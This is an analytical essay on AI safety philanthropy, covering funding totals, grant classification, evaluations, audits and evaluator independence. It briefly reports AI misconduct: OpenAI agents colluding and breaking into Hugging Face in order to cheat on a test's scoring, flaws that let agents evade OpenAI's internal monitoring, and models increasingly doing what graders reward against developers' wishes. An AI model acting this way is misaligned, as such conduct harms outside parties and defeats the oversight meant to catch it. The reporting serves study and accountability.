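One more safety paper at the three conferences would have increased the year's total by a ninth in 2019, compared with about a thousandth in 2026. How much this reduces the value of a grant depends on whether somebody else would have found the same result.

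Suppose that n teams are already looking for a method and each has a chance p of finding it. An extra team makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail, which has a probability of

p(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the method is fairly easy to find, with p = 5%, an extra team adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of success when there are 10 other teams, but only 0.4 points when there are 50. If the method is hard to find, with p = 0.5%, the extra team adds about 0.5 points with 10 other teams and 0.4 with 50. More outside research therefore greatly reduces the value of funding easy results, but hardly changes the value of trying something difficult. Inoculation prompting was probably one of the easier methods to find, since several teams reached it at about the same time.

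Funders can also look for neglected subjects. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 conference papers and would probably keep growing without new grants. A subject with very few papers may be a better choice, though a funder should first check whether its researchers publish elsewhere. The researchers who counted the papers similarly recommended paying more attention to the quality and relevance of research and less to the number of papers and researchers.

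Papers are nonrival, but people have limited time to read them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, most of which its author considers insubstantial. The author blames academic careers, which reward new and frequently cited papers whether or not they make AI safer. The author is new to the field and did not measure the papers' effects, so this is only an impression. But if it is even partly right, another mediocre paper does slight harm by making the good ones harder to find.

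The author responded by making the database free and searchable, so that anyone starting a project can find the relevant methods and data. Both this kind of work and replications of important experiments become more useful as the number of papers grows. Neither is as likely as a new result to be accepted at a major conference, which is a good reason for donors to fund both.

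## Shared evaluations and standards

A company that adopts a published safety method still has to find out whether the method worked. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of hacking tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A standard is an agreed requirement, which may cover how to run a test, what result a model needs before release, or what its developer has to publish. A test score alone doesn't oblige anyone to act, so people who run evaluations often want standards as well.

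A common test becomes more useful as more developers run it, because people can compare their models. If n developers run the same test, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of models to compare, which is one pair for two developers, 10 for five, and 45 for ten. If the ten developers split evenly between two tests, only 20 of the 45 comparisons remain. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says governments need comparable results, among other things, for their testing to produce more than "the appearance of safety".

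The drawback of a shared test is that if it misses a dangerous ability, all ten models will pass. A few tests with many users each are probably better than a single test or ten private ones.

### Open tools, benchmarks and a common report

In May 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. The author of a test supplies the tasks, the steps a model may take to solve them, and a way to score the answers. Inspect then runs the test on whichever model the user chooses. A university group and a company can therefore run the same test in the same way, and people who design new tests don't have to write their own software to run them.

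A benchmark is a fixed test on which many developers report results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes SafeBench, a competition that awarded $250,000 to eight new safety benchmarks chosen from nearly a hundred entries. Three won $50,000 each, including Cybench, which measures how well models can hack. This is cheap for eight tests anyone can use, though some would surely have appeared without a prize.

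The scores from ARC Prize's reasoning benchmark are a public good, but they stay meaningful only because the nonprofit keeps some tasks private. Published tasks lose their value once developers train on them. ARC Prize publishes some tasks, uses others only with model providers that agree not to keep the data, and restricts a last set to a few trusted parties. If the gap between scores on the public and the partly hidden tasks narrows, the partly hidden ones may have leaked. ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

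Governments also need a shared account of the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each, and some 30 countries nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still rely on the same facts. It is also free, which gives small countries access to a review they could hardly have commissioned alone.

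### Scarce access and scarce seats

Anyone can run Inspect on a model that is on sale. Testing a model before release requires the company's permission, and a thorough test may need more than the finished model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, meaning the hidden pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Apollo expects signs of scheming to appear partway through training and then disappear from view before training ends. It wants outsiders to see unfinished versions of the model, the training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. Each of these reveals more trade secrets than the one before, so a company will probably share it with fewer people.

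Evaluators have secrets to protect too. If they send hidden questions to a model through its owner's service, the owner can read them, and companies almost never hand over a copy of the model instead. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) published a test of a Google model that avoided both problems:

1. AVERI and Google approved the code that would run.
2. Google's model and AVERI's questions, both encrypted, went into a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look inside.
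3. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

The test was a pilot with several weaknesses. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting all of Google's code. AVERI also relied on Google's own services to verify the sealed computer. Its report to Google was confidential and nobody published a score, so the public learned about the method but nothing about the model. Still, the method should add less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which should get cheaper with practice. Companies would then have fewer reasons to refuse access, and access would become less of a positional good.

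Seats on bodies that write standards are likely to stay scarce. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate one another under government supervision. A safety group with a seat on such a body could help design a test that every member must take. This would do more for a weakest-link good, such as caution among developers, than a seat on one company's board would. However, the companies that set up the body will probably have a large say in who else gets a seat.

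### METR's two cases at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate the agents' behavior at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart messaged each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat.

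OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed to seven questions. It could remove any nonpublic information from the report, and the investigators could say whether they thought the removals were important. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, apart from cases they pointed out. The agreement did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were good enough. The investigators also could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

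On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued against calling such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and METR's access to the next incident would depend entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Another noted that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and then invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in their data. They began with about 285 records of agents' activity and ended with about 1,300. OpenAI was therefore generous with evidence about the questions it had agreed to, and the restrictions mattered most for other questions.

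Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about goodwill. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They wrote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Few evaluators admit this so openly, but any evaluator who wants to be invited back has the same reason to be gentle.

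In October, METR reported on one of the subjects that the July agreement with OpenAI had left out. According to its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. They found that the system missed some of the agents' activity and that agents could, in principle, get around it. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since repaired the flaws affecting the safeguards it relies on, and that METR had not checked the repairs. An evaluator with a right to return could have checked them.

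In both cases, a positional input produced a public good. The value of each depends on what people would have learned without it. OpenAI published its own account of the July attack, so METR's contribution was to confirm much of what happened and to explain the agents' reasoning in more detail. The October review probably added more, because a company has little reason to publish a list of weaknesses in its own monitoring, and OpenAI's engineers might not have found all of them.

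### Who pays, who publishes and who can end the access

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's August investigation | METR's donors, with free use of OpenAI's models | METR writes the report, and OpenAI can remove nonpublic information | OpenAI |
| AVERI's test of a Google model | AVERI, with no payment from Google | The partners published the method and kept the results confidential | Google |
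| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer has to publish a summary | The developer can't refuse an audit, but may be able to change auditors |

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million from a client over the next few years, and a critical report would cut the chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%. Honesty would then cost the auditor $4 million on average. If a regulator assigned the auditor instead, the company could pay the same fee and the auditor would not lose money by being honest. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI and used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has suggested a rule like this, under which "auditees can pay but not select". He has also suggested that the industry pay into a common fund.

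An unpaid evaluator can face the same pressure, because it may lose access, rather than fees, if its report is critical. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Refusing cash is still worthwhile, because an evaluator that loses free computing can look for another supplier, while one that loses half its budget may have to lay off staff.

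Some critics want evaluators to be independent of more than the AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that people have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, the movement behind many of the field's donors. Government testers avoid this problem but can have others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess. But a government tester's priorities can change quickly, as they did in 2025 when the US government's AI testing institute was given a new name and purpose.

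Control over publication is the easiest of these matters to settle in advance. An agreement can list what a company may remove, such as trade secrets and security details, and let the evaluator say when it disagrees. A company's power to end access is harder to limit by contract, because the company breaks no promise by not inviting the evaluator back.

### A club of companies and a prize for inspections

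Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to cooperate on safety. Its members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses and threats they find in their models, and this information is a club good. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million that started in October 2023 and supports independent research. The fund's backers include the four companies, the Packard and McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn.

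The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, that received more than $5 million in total. Apollo Research, for example, is building ways to detect scheming in AI agents, and SecureBio is testing whether agents could carry out tasks that lead to large-scale harm. If the recipients publish this work, everyone can use it, so a club like the Forum can fund a public good.

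The fund resembles the common fund that Brundage suggested. Its money comes from four companies and several donors, so one company would find it hard to punish a critic the fund supports. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, originally ran the fund, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The companies' own association now manages grants to people who study the companies' models, which Brundage's rule would prevent.

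In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI companies. According to Manifund, Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two that other funders give, up to another $5 million. The full $20 million therefore depends on others giving $10 million. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (Yang, 2026) explains that an independent group with AI auditing experience would start each inspection and take the main responsibility for it. A rival company would work for this group as a contractor, lending experts and computing power. The inspected company would have to agree to let them in.

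The inspectors would look for risks that exist before release, such as a model escaping or being stolen. A rival company has engineers who know where to look, and it can send far more people than METR's team of three. It also has an interest in the result, because a model that escapes from one company endangers all the others. However, its engineers might learn trade secrets, and two companies that inspect each other could both decide to be lenient. The independent supervisor is supposed to prevent this, though it would rely on the same companies for its experts. The prize, which has no deadline, gives evaluators a good reason to try to arrange an inspection, but $20 million is unlikely to persuade a frontier company that doesn't want one.

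### How law sets a common floor

Frontier companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, starting with Anthropic's scaling policy in 2023. A company that does this alone takes on burdens that its less careful rivals avoid. A law gives all companies the same minimum duties and makes it harder for any of them to drop a practice that becomes inconvenient.

| Rule | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
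| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | Signatories give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
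| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Developers with revenue above $500 million commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for the California and New York dates and duties, and it adds that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Both states require developers to write and publish their own frameworks. Illinois adds outside auditors, but if they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company could pass by promising very little. According to Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*, New York's law also creates a state office that will assess frontier models, which may partly fill this gap.

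The EU code comes closest to dealing with the problem METR had in August. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. The company is then obliged to give evaluators access that it could otherwise refuse. It can still dispute who is qualified and how much access is adequate, so the code's effect depends heavily on how strictly European officials interpret "qualified" and "adequate".

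At the federal level, the United States still relies on voluntary pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Congress could still override the state laws, which was the main dispute over the Great American AI Act.

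A mandatory test can be weak too. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. An agency with too few staff would therefore do little more than delay releases. Audits also need qualified people, most of whom already work for evaluators, companies or government institutes. When the Illinois requirement begins, new audit firms may hire some of METR's staff, leaving fewer people to investigate the next incident.

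### Flattering tests, incumbents and lost research time

Developers can choose the results that make them look good. According to MINT Research, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its model before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 20 points above average, and a company could publish that score alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies' tests of dangerous abilities covered too few risks and had weak validity, and that outside reviews were "far from independent".

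Hidden test questions and a duty to report every version tested would stop most of this, but they would help less with dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An imperfect test is still useful when a model fails it, because the failure is evidence of a real problem, but it is a mistake to treat a pass as proof of safety.

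Large companies may also shape standards to suit themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) points out that both companies were calling for outside checks while developing private systems of oversight, which raises the question of who will choose the overseers. Defenders can reply that these companies know the most about frontier models, and that the revenue thresholds in New York and Illinois spare small competitors the cost of complying. The thresholds address the complaint that standards keep out newcomers, but they don't stop the largest companies from writing easy rules for themselves. Public drafts and seats for people with no stake in the industry would do more to prevent that. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, goes further, arguing for oversight that does not need the industry's permission.

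Evaluations also take time from people who could be looking for ways to make models safer. Greenblatt could not use the days he spent at OpenAI for research on AI control. But alignment researchers need tests to learn whether their methods work, and some evaluations are alignment research. Apollo studied unfinished versions of an OpenAI model that had received no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version did what it expected the grader to reward, against its developers' wishes, 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. Anyone trying to prevent this behavior would want to know that it became more common during training. The objection is more convincing for tests of general ability, which companies run anyway because customers want to see the scores. Donors could leave most of those tests to the companies and pay for tests of whether safeguards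 work.

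## How the money divides

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to its September announcement, it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts all of the funder's AI risk grants up to 2023 at $330 million.

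Funders usually sort grants by subject, such as policy or technical research. These categories don't show whether the money paid for positions or public goods, so estimating the split requires labeling individual grants.

### The main funders

Manifund's bulletin of November 2026 lists what the other funders gave in 2025 and what they will probably give in 2026. Most of the 2026 figures are estimates. Among the less familiar funders, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, AISTOF is a multi-donor fund that fills urgent gaps, and the GTR AI Safety Fund distributes money from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor.

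| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring materials that Longview later took down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that also covers causes such as animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | A plan, with more than $60 million raised by August |
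| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | About $15 million (estimate) | $40 million | Private communications with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost nothing | $11 million | Projected from the first ten months |
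| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | About $10 million | €50 million spread over three to seven years |

With Coefficient's $1 billion and two smaller funders, the 2026 figures add up to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient's share is 54%, down from about 72% in 2025. The other funders may give less than expected. The total would be about $1.55 billion, and Coefficient's share nearly two thirds, if the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it has described, Longview stays at the $75 million it directed to all causes in 2025, Astralis stops at $60 million, and AISTOF gives the $25 million that another Manifund database estimates.

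Some of the money appears twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year, $25.6 million grant in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks this double counting hardly changes the overall picture.

Donors who give through more than one fund matter more. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Different people judge the applications to those rounds, however.

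The figures for Coefficient also depend on what they include. Manifund counts $409 million for 2025 by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. The lists omit some large grants. Coefficient's description of its $351 million doesn't mention policy work, where positional spending is most likely.

### Labeling the largest grants

The coding rule gives each grant one label for what its work depends on and another for what it produces. The table applies this rule to ten large grants with public amounts from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient. The two CSET grants share one row.

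| Grant | Amount | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | Positional | Positional |
| CSET, 2019 and 2021 | About $94 million | Positional | Mixed |
| RAND, 2023 | Over $15 million | Positional | Mixed |
| BlueDot Impact, 2025 | $25.6 million | Ordinary | Field-building |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | $36.6 million | Ordinary, with some restricted access | Public |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Over $70 million | Ordinary, with some restricted access | Public |
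| Resolution, 2026 | $160 million | Ordinary | Public |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $68 million | Ordinary | Public |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute, 2026 | $10 million | Ordinary | Field-building |

CSET and RAND both publish research and advise officials. No source divides the grants between these activities, so they count as mixed.

Of the grants classed as public, Resolution's is the least certain to belong there because Resolution is new. If it shared its best results only with AI companies, part of the $160 million would buy a club good. Redwood can do much of its research with models that anyone can use, but its chief scientist needed OpenAI's permission to help investigate the July attack on Hugging Face.

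The grants total about $509 million. About 66% went to public goods, 7% to field-building, 21% to mixed work and 6% to a positional gain. The positional share is therefore between 6% and 27%, depending on how much of the mixed money paid for private influence. Counting grants by their inputs, meaning whether the work may depend on a scarce position, gives a higher range. The OpenAI, CSET and RAND grants make up 27% of the total, and adding both Redwood grants raises this to 48%.

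These grants are not a representative sample of the funder's work. Coefficient chose which 2026 grants to name in a post about its growing ambitions, while the OpenAI and CSET grants became well known partly because people criticized them. A funder has less reason to announce a grant for private meetings with officials, and publicity could make such meetings harder to get. The four grants from 2026 total $308 million, less than a third of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. None of the listed grants since 2025 is positional in its output, but this could be because the list includes no recent policy grants.

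Election money offers a rough check on the range. If all of the $80 million that Public First Action says it has raised counted as positional and none of the $1.85 billion did, the positional share would be about 4%. A 27% share would require about $450 million more for seats and private influence. If none of that came from Coefficient's $1 billion for technical work, security and field-building, it would be more than half of what all the other funders expect to give. The low end therefore seems closer to the truth for donated money in 2026.

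Counting people instead of dollars could give positional strategies a much higher share. Of the roughly 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 count, about 90 did technical work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, and 500 did policy or other nontechnical work. If only the 90 company jobs depend on a scarce position, the share is 8%. If all the nontechnical jobs do too, it is 54%, though many of the people in them write reports that anyone can read.

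### Evaluations in the 2024 grants

In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* examined which kinds of technical work Open Philanthropy was funding. The author downloaded its grant list, removed the policy grants and sorted the rest by type of work, mostly going by their names, and admitted that the sorting contained errors. Of the $28 million in technical safety grants listed so far that year, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarking. Other technical funding was projected to fall to $11 million in 2024, from $62 million in 2022.

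*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* raised the concern that evaluations would show when dangerous systems appeared without stopping anyone from building them. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who commented on the analysis agreed with most of it and explained that many of the grants came from one request for proposals. Another reader noted that the analysis left out a lot of technical field-building that Open Philanthropy paid for from a different budget.

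The 68% figure covers only part of 2024. About $19 million of the $28 million in the analysis went to evaluations. Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter put technical safety giving for the full year at $46 million, which leaves $18 million outside the analysis. The full-year share for evaluations would be 41% if none of that $18 million went to them and 80% if all of it did.

The 68% figure probably stopped being true in 2025. Technical giving rose to $157 million across more than 200 grants, after Coefficient asked for proposals in several research areas. For evaluations to keep that share, spending on them would have had to rise from at most $37 million to $107 million. The largest grants of 2026 also suggest a lower share for evaluations. Resolution works on alignment and Redwood on control, while Epoch, which runs benchmarks, received 22% of the money in the four named grants. An exact figure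 would require sorting the later grants in the same way.

Most of the 2024 evaluation grants would count as public under the coding rule if the recipients published their tests. The complaint was about which public goods the funder bought, so the 68% figure doesn't indicate how much it spent on positions.

### What the totals leave out

AI companies may spend as much on safety as the largest donors do, but they don't publish comparable budgets. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Olson counted about 373 safety staff. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing power, which is only a guess, the total would be about $373 million, slightly more than Coefficient committed in 2025. Some of that work is published in papers, but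 some makes only the company's own product safer, and outsiders can't tell how much.

Political money is also partly hidden. Super PACs have to name their donors, but American nonprofits that campaign on issues usually don't. Anthropic chose to announce its $40 million in gifts to Public First Action, but another donor could give the same amount to a similar group without any public record. Hidden gifts like this would mostly add to the positional share, because they pay for influence over elections or officials.

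Grant lists don't include influence that costs nothing. For example, a researcher may advise a friend who runs an AI company, or a former official may call an old colleague. METR's investigation at OpenAI also depended on access that most researchers could not have bought. Organizations that get most of their influence this way will appear to spend almost nothing on positions.

Lists of grants also leave out investments and donated computing power. Nvidia promised in October to give computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this out of its main table. Coefficient also invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and Manifund reports that it expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. If an investment came with a board seat, a list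 of grants would not show that seat.

### Wealth from AI companies

Safety funding already depends on technology fortunes such as Moskovitz's and Tallinn's. The next donors will have made far more of their wealth from the companies that safety groups study. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Many employees may give too.

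In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. At 10% a year, they would give away $37 billion annually. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, compared this to "four or five Gates Foundations a year", but said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that nobody knew how much would come to Coefficient. If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would get $1.85 billion a year, as much as all the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026.

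That share is far from certain. Donors with broad interests often find other causes more urgent or better proven. Coefficient itself has promised $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 to programs recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective global health charities. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) explains that Coefficient is giving faster partly because it expects other donors to put much more into similar programs.

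Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the November valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund. It may add another 2% each time its value grows by half above a set baseline. The fund's main example of a possible use so far is help for workers who lose out to AI. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has decided who will choose the beneficiaries or how open the process will be.

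The OpenAI Foundation is further along, but outsiders can't judge its safety grants until it publishes them. By late September it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million. Its AI program, which it calls "AI resilience", covers AI model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Donors who grew rich from AI could favor the companies that made them rich. Suppose a founder holds $1 billion in shares and considers giving $5 million to a group that wants a strict safety law. If the group has a 10% chance of getting the law passed, and the law would lower the share price by 5%, the founder's shares lose $5 million on average. Counting that loss, the gift costs the founder an average of $10 million. A founder who has promised to give away 80% of those shares still has a reason to hesitate, because a lower price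 leaves less money for every other cause.

A donor can be biased without being greedy. Someone who spent years at Anthropic may sincerely believe that safety research works best alongside powerful models, and so may fund that research and turn down groups that want a pause. People will suspect Coefficient of this kind of bias because it is popular with Anthropic's executives. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith. The best evidence of its independence would be grants to serious critics of Anthropic, including some that Anthropic's donors dislike.

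TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out another danger, that money for independent scrutiny may rise and fall with AI share prices. If the shares halved, $37 billion a year would fall to about $18.5 billion, perhaps just as struggling companies were cutting their own safety teams. Donors can limit this risk by selling some shares early and making multi-year grants. Epoch's new grant runs for three years and Redwood's for two, so neither group would have to lay people off as soon as share prices fell.

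### Rules that keep funders independent

Coefficient's main safeguard is to donate any equity it gets from investing in for-profit companies. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the charity will receive this equity, and by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, will keep a stake. If an AI policy that Coefficient supports makes one of these companies more valuable, the profit will go to the charity to buy mosquito nets.

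Giving away the equity removes one conflict of interest at little cost, since the proceeds can go to other causes Coefficient funds, such as malaria charities. But donors who still own shares in AI companies can create another. A grantmaker who hopes for a large gift from an Anthropic founder could be tempted to avoid offending that founder, even if Coefficient owns no Anthropic shares.

The Astralis Foundation deals with that problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also refuses money from governments and political parties active in AI policy. Well over a dozen donors in several countries fund its grants, and it says that none of them dominates. If it reaches its 2026 target of $100 million, it will show that a fairly large funder can follow such a rule. Following the rule will mean giving up more money if most new funding for AI safety comes from people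 at AI companies. A few funders with Astralis's policy could then still pay for the audits and investigations where independence matters most, while others accept the gifts and spend them on training or basic research.

Under a different kind of restriction, Anthropic's fund cannot use any of its Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying or political giving. This rules out the most obviously positional uses, but it also prevents the fund from supporting campaigns for stricter safety laws. The company can still make political gifts from its other money, as it did for Public First Action.

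The OpenAI Foundation can't easily copy Coefficient's rule, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares and its power to appoint the company's directors is part of its purpose. It could instead publish every grant when it is made and let outside experts choose some of its safety grants. Other funders can make the Foundation less important by supporting work it avoids. Lisa Beckers, who runs the foundation behind the GTR fund, cited the shortage of "independent capital" as one reason for starting the fund.

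### Too few people to give the money away

Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff work on Coefficient's AI grants, including 43 people on teams that focus on AI. If Coefficient commits $1 billion this year, each of those 43 will be responsible for an average of about $23 million.

In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, because creating new organizations takes so much staff time. By September, it expected to nearly triple its commitments. It had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It also makes larger grants, and most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from this year. A $160 million grant may take more work to check than a $1 million grant,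 but it surely takes less work per dollar.

Large grants save time, but they favor groups that grantmakers already know. The founder of a small group then has to compete for the attention of a few busy people, much as people compete for an official's time. BlueDot instead makes many small grants. By November 1 it had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million in total, or about $7,000 each. It decides on its smallest grants in about five days on average. Quick small grants can help many newcomers, but BlueDot's total is less than 6% of Resolution's, so grants like these can't absorb much of the expected money.

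The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on part-time advisers instead, and had trouble when its money grew. Its 2026 main round distributed about twice the maximum it had expected. The chief executive of the company that runs the process said there had been confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications the evaluators recommended had not gone forward. A process that works for $35 million a year may need to change to handle $64 million.

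Funders also hire grantmakers from each other. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to work on curing diseases, and in July it hired Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety program at Schmidt Sciences. By November 1, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced the winners of two AI safety funding calls that it had planned to decide by the end of summer. The delay may have other causes, but if the vacancy contributed, hiring Belinsky helped the OpenAI Foundation and hurt researchers waiting for Schmidt Sciences' money.

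Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September, tries to create organizations that can use large sums well. It offers three sizes of funding:

- $200,000 to $2 million for a founder who is just starting.
- $2 million to $20 million for an organization that is ready to build a team.
- $20 million to more than $200 million for one that is ready to grow quickly.

To give away $1 billion at $2 million per grant, Coefficient would have to make 500 grants, more than twice as many as its public lists show for 2025. But ten grants would be enough if they went to new organizations that could each spend $100 million a year well. Building such organizations is slow and risky, because Coefficient has to find founders and help them start, and some will fail. It thinks the extra work will prove worthwhile later, and the growth of MATS from a small first grant somewhat supports this view.

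Money that arrives before these organizations are ready may mostly raise prices. If each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count got a $50,000 raise, donors would spend another $55 million a year without adding anyone to the field. It is easier to buy computing power than to hire people, and Coefficient now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more computing power.

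## When positional investment is justified

A funder that buys a position gives up the research, tests or training that the same money and people could have produced. Buying it makes sense if five premises are true:

1. A few actors will make choices about AI that matter far more than anyone else's.
2. The position will still be in the same hands when they make those choices.
3. Its holder can change the choice and will change it for the better.
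4. Nobody as good would otherwise hold the position.
5. The gain is larger than the price, the acceleration cost (the harm from speeding up AI) and the value of the public goods given up.

A recent test case is OpenAI's appointment of Paul Christiano to its nonprofit board in September 2026, reported in Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, also joined the committee that can stop a release. He offered expertise, whereas Open Philanthropy had offered $30 million. People in AI safety disagreed strongly about whether he should have accepted the seat.

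### What critics say about each premise

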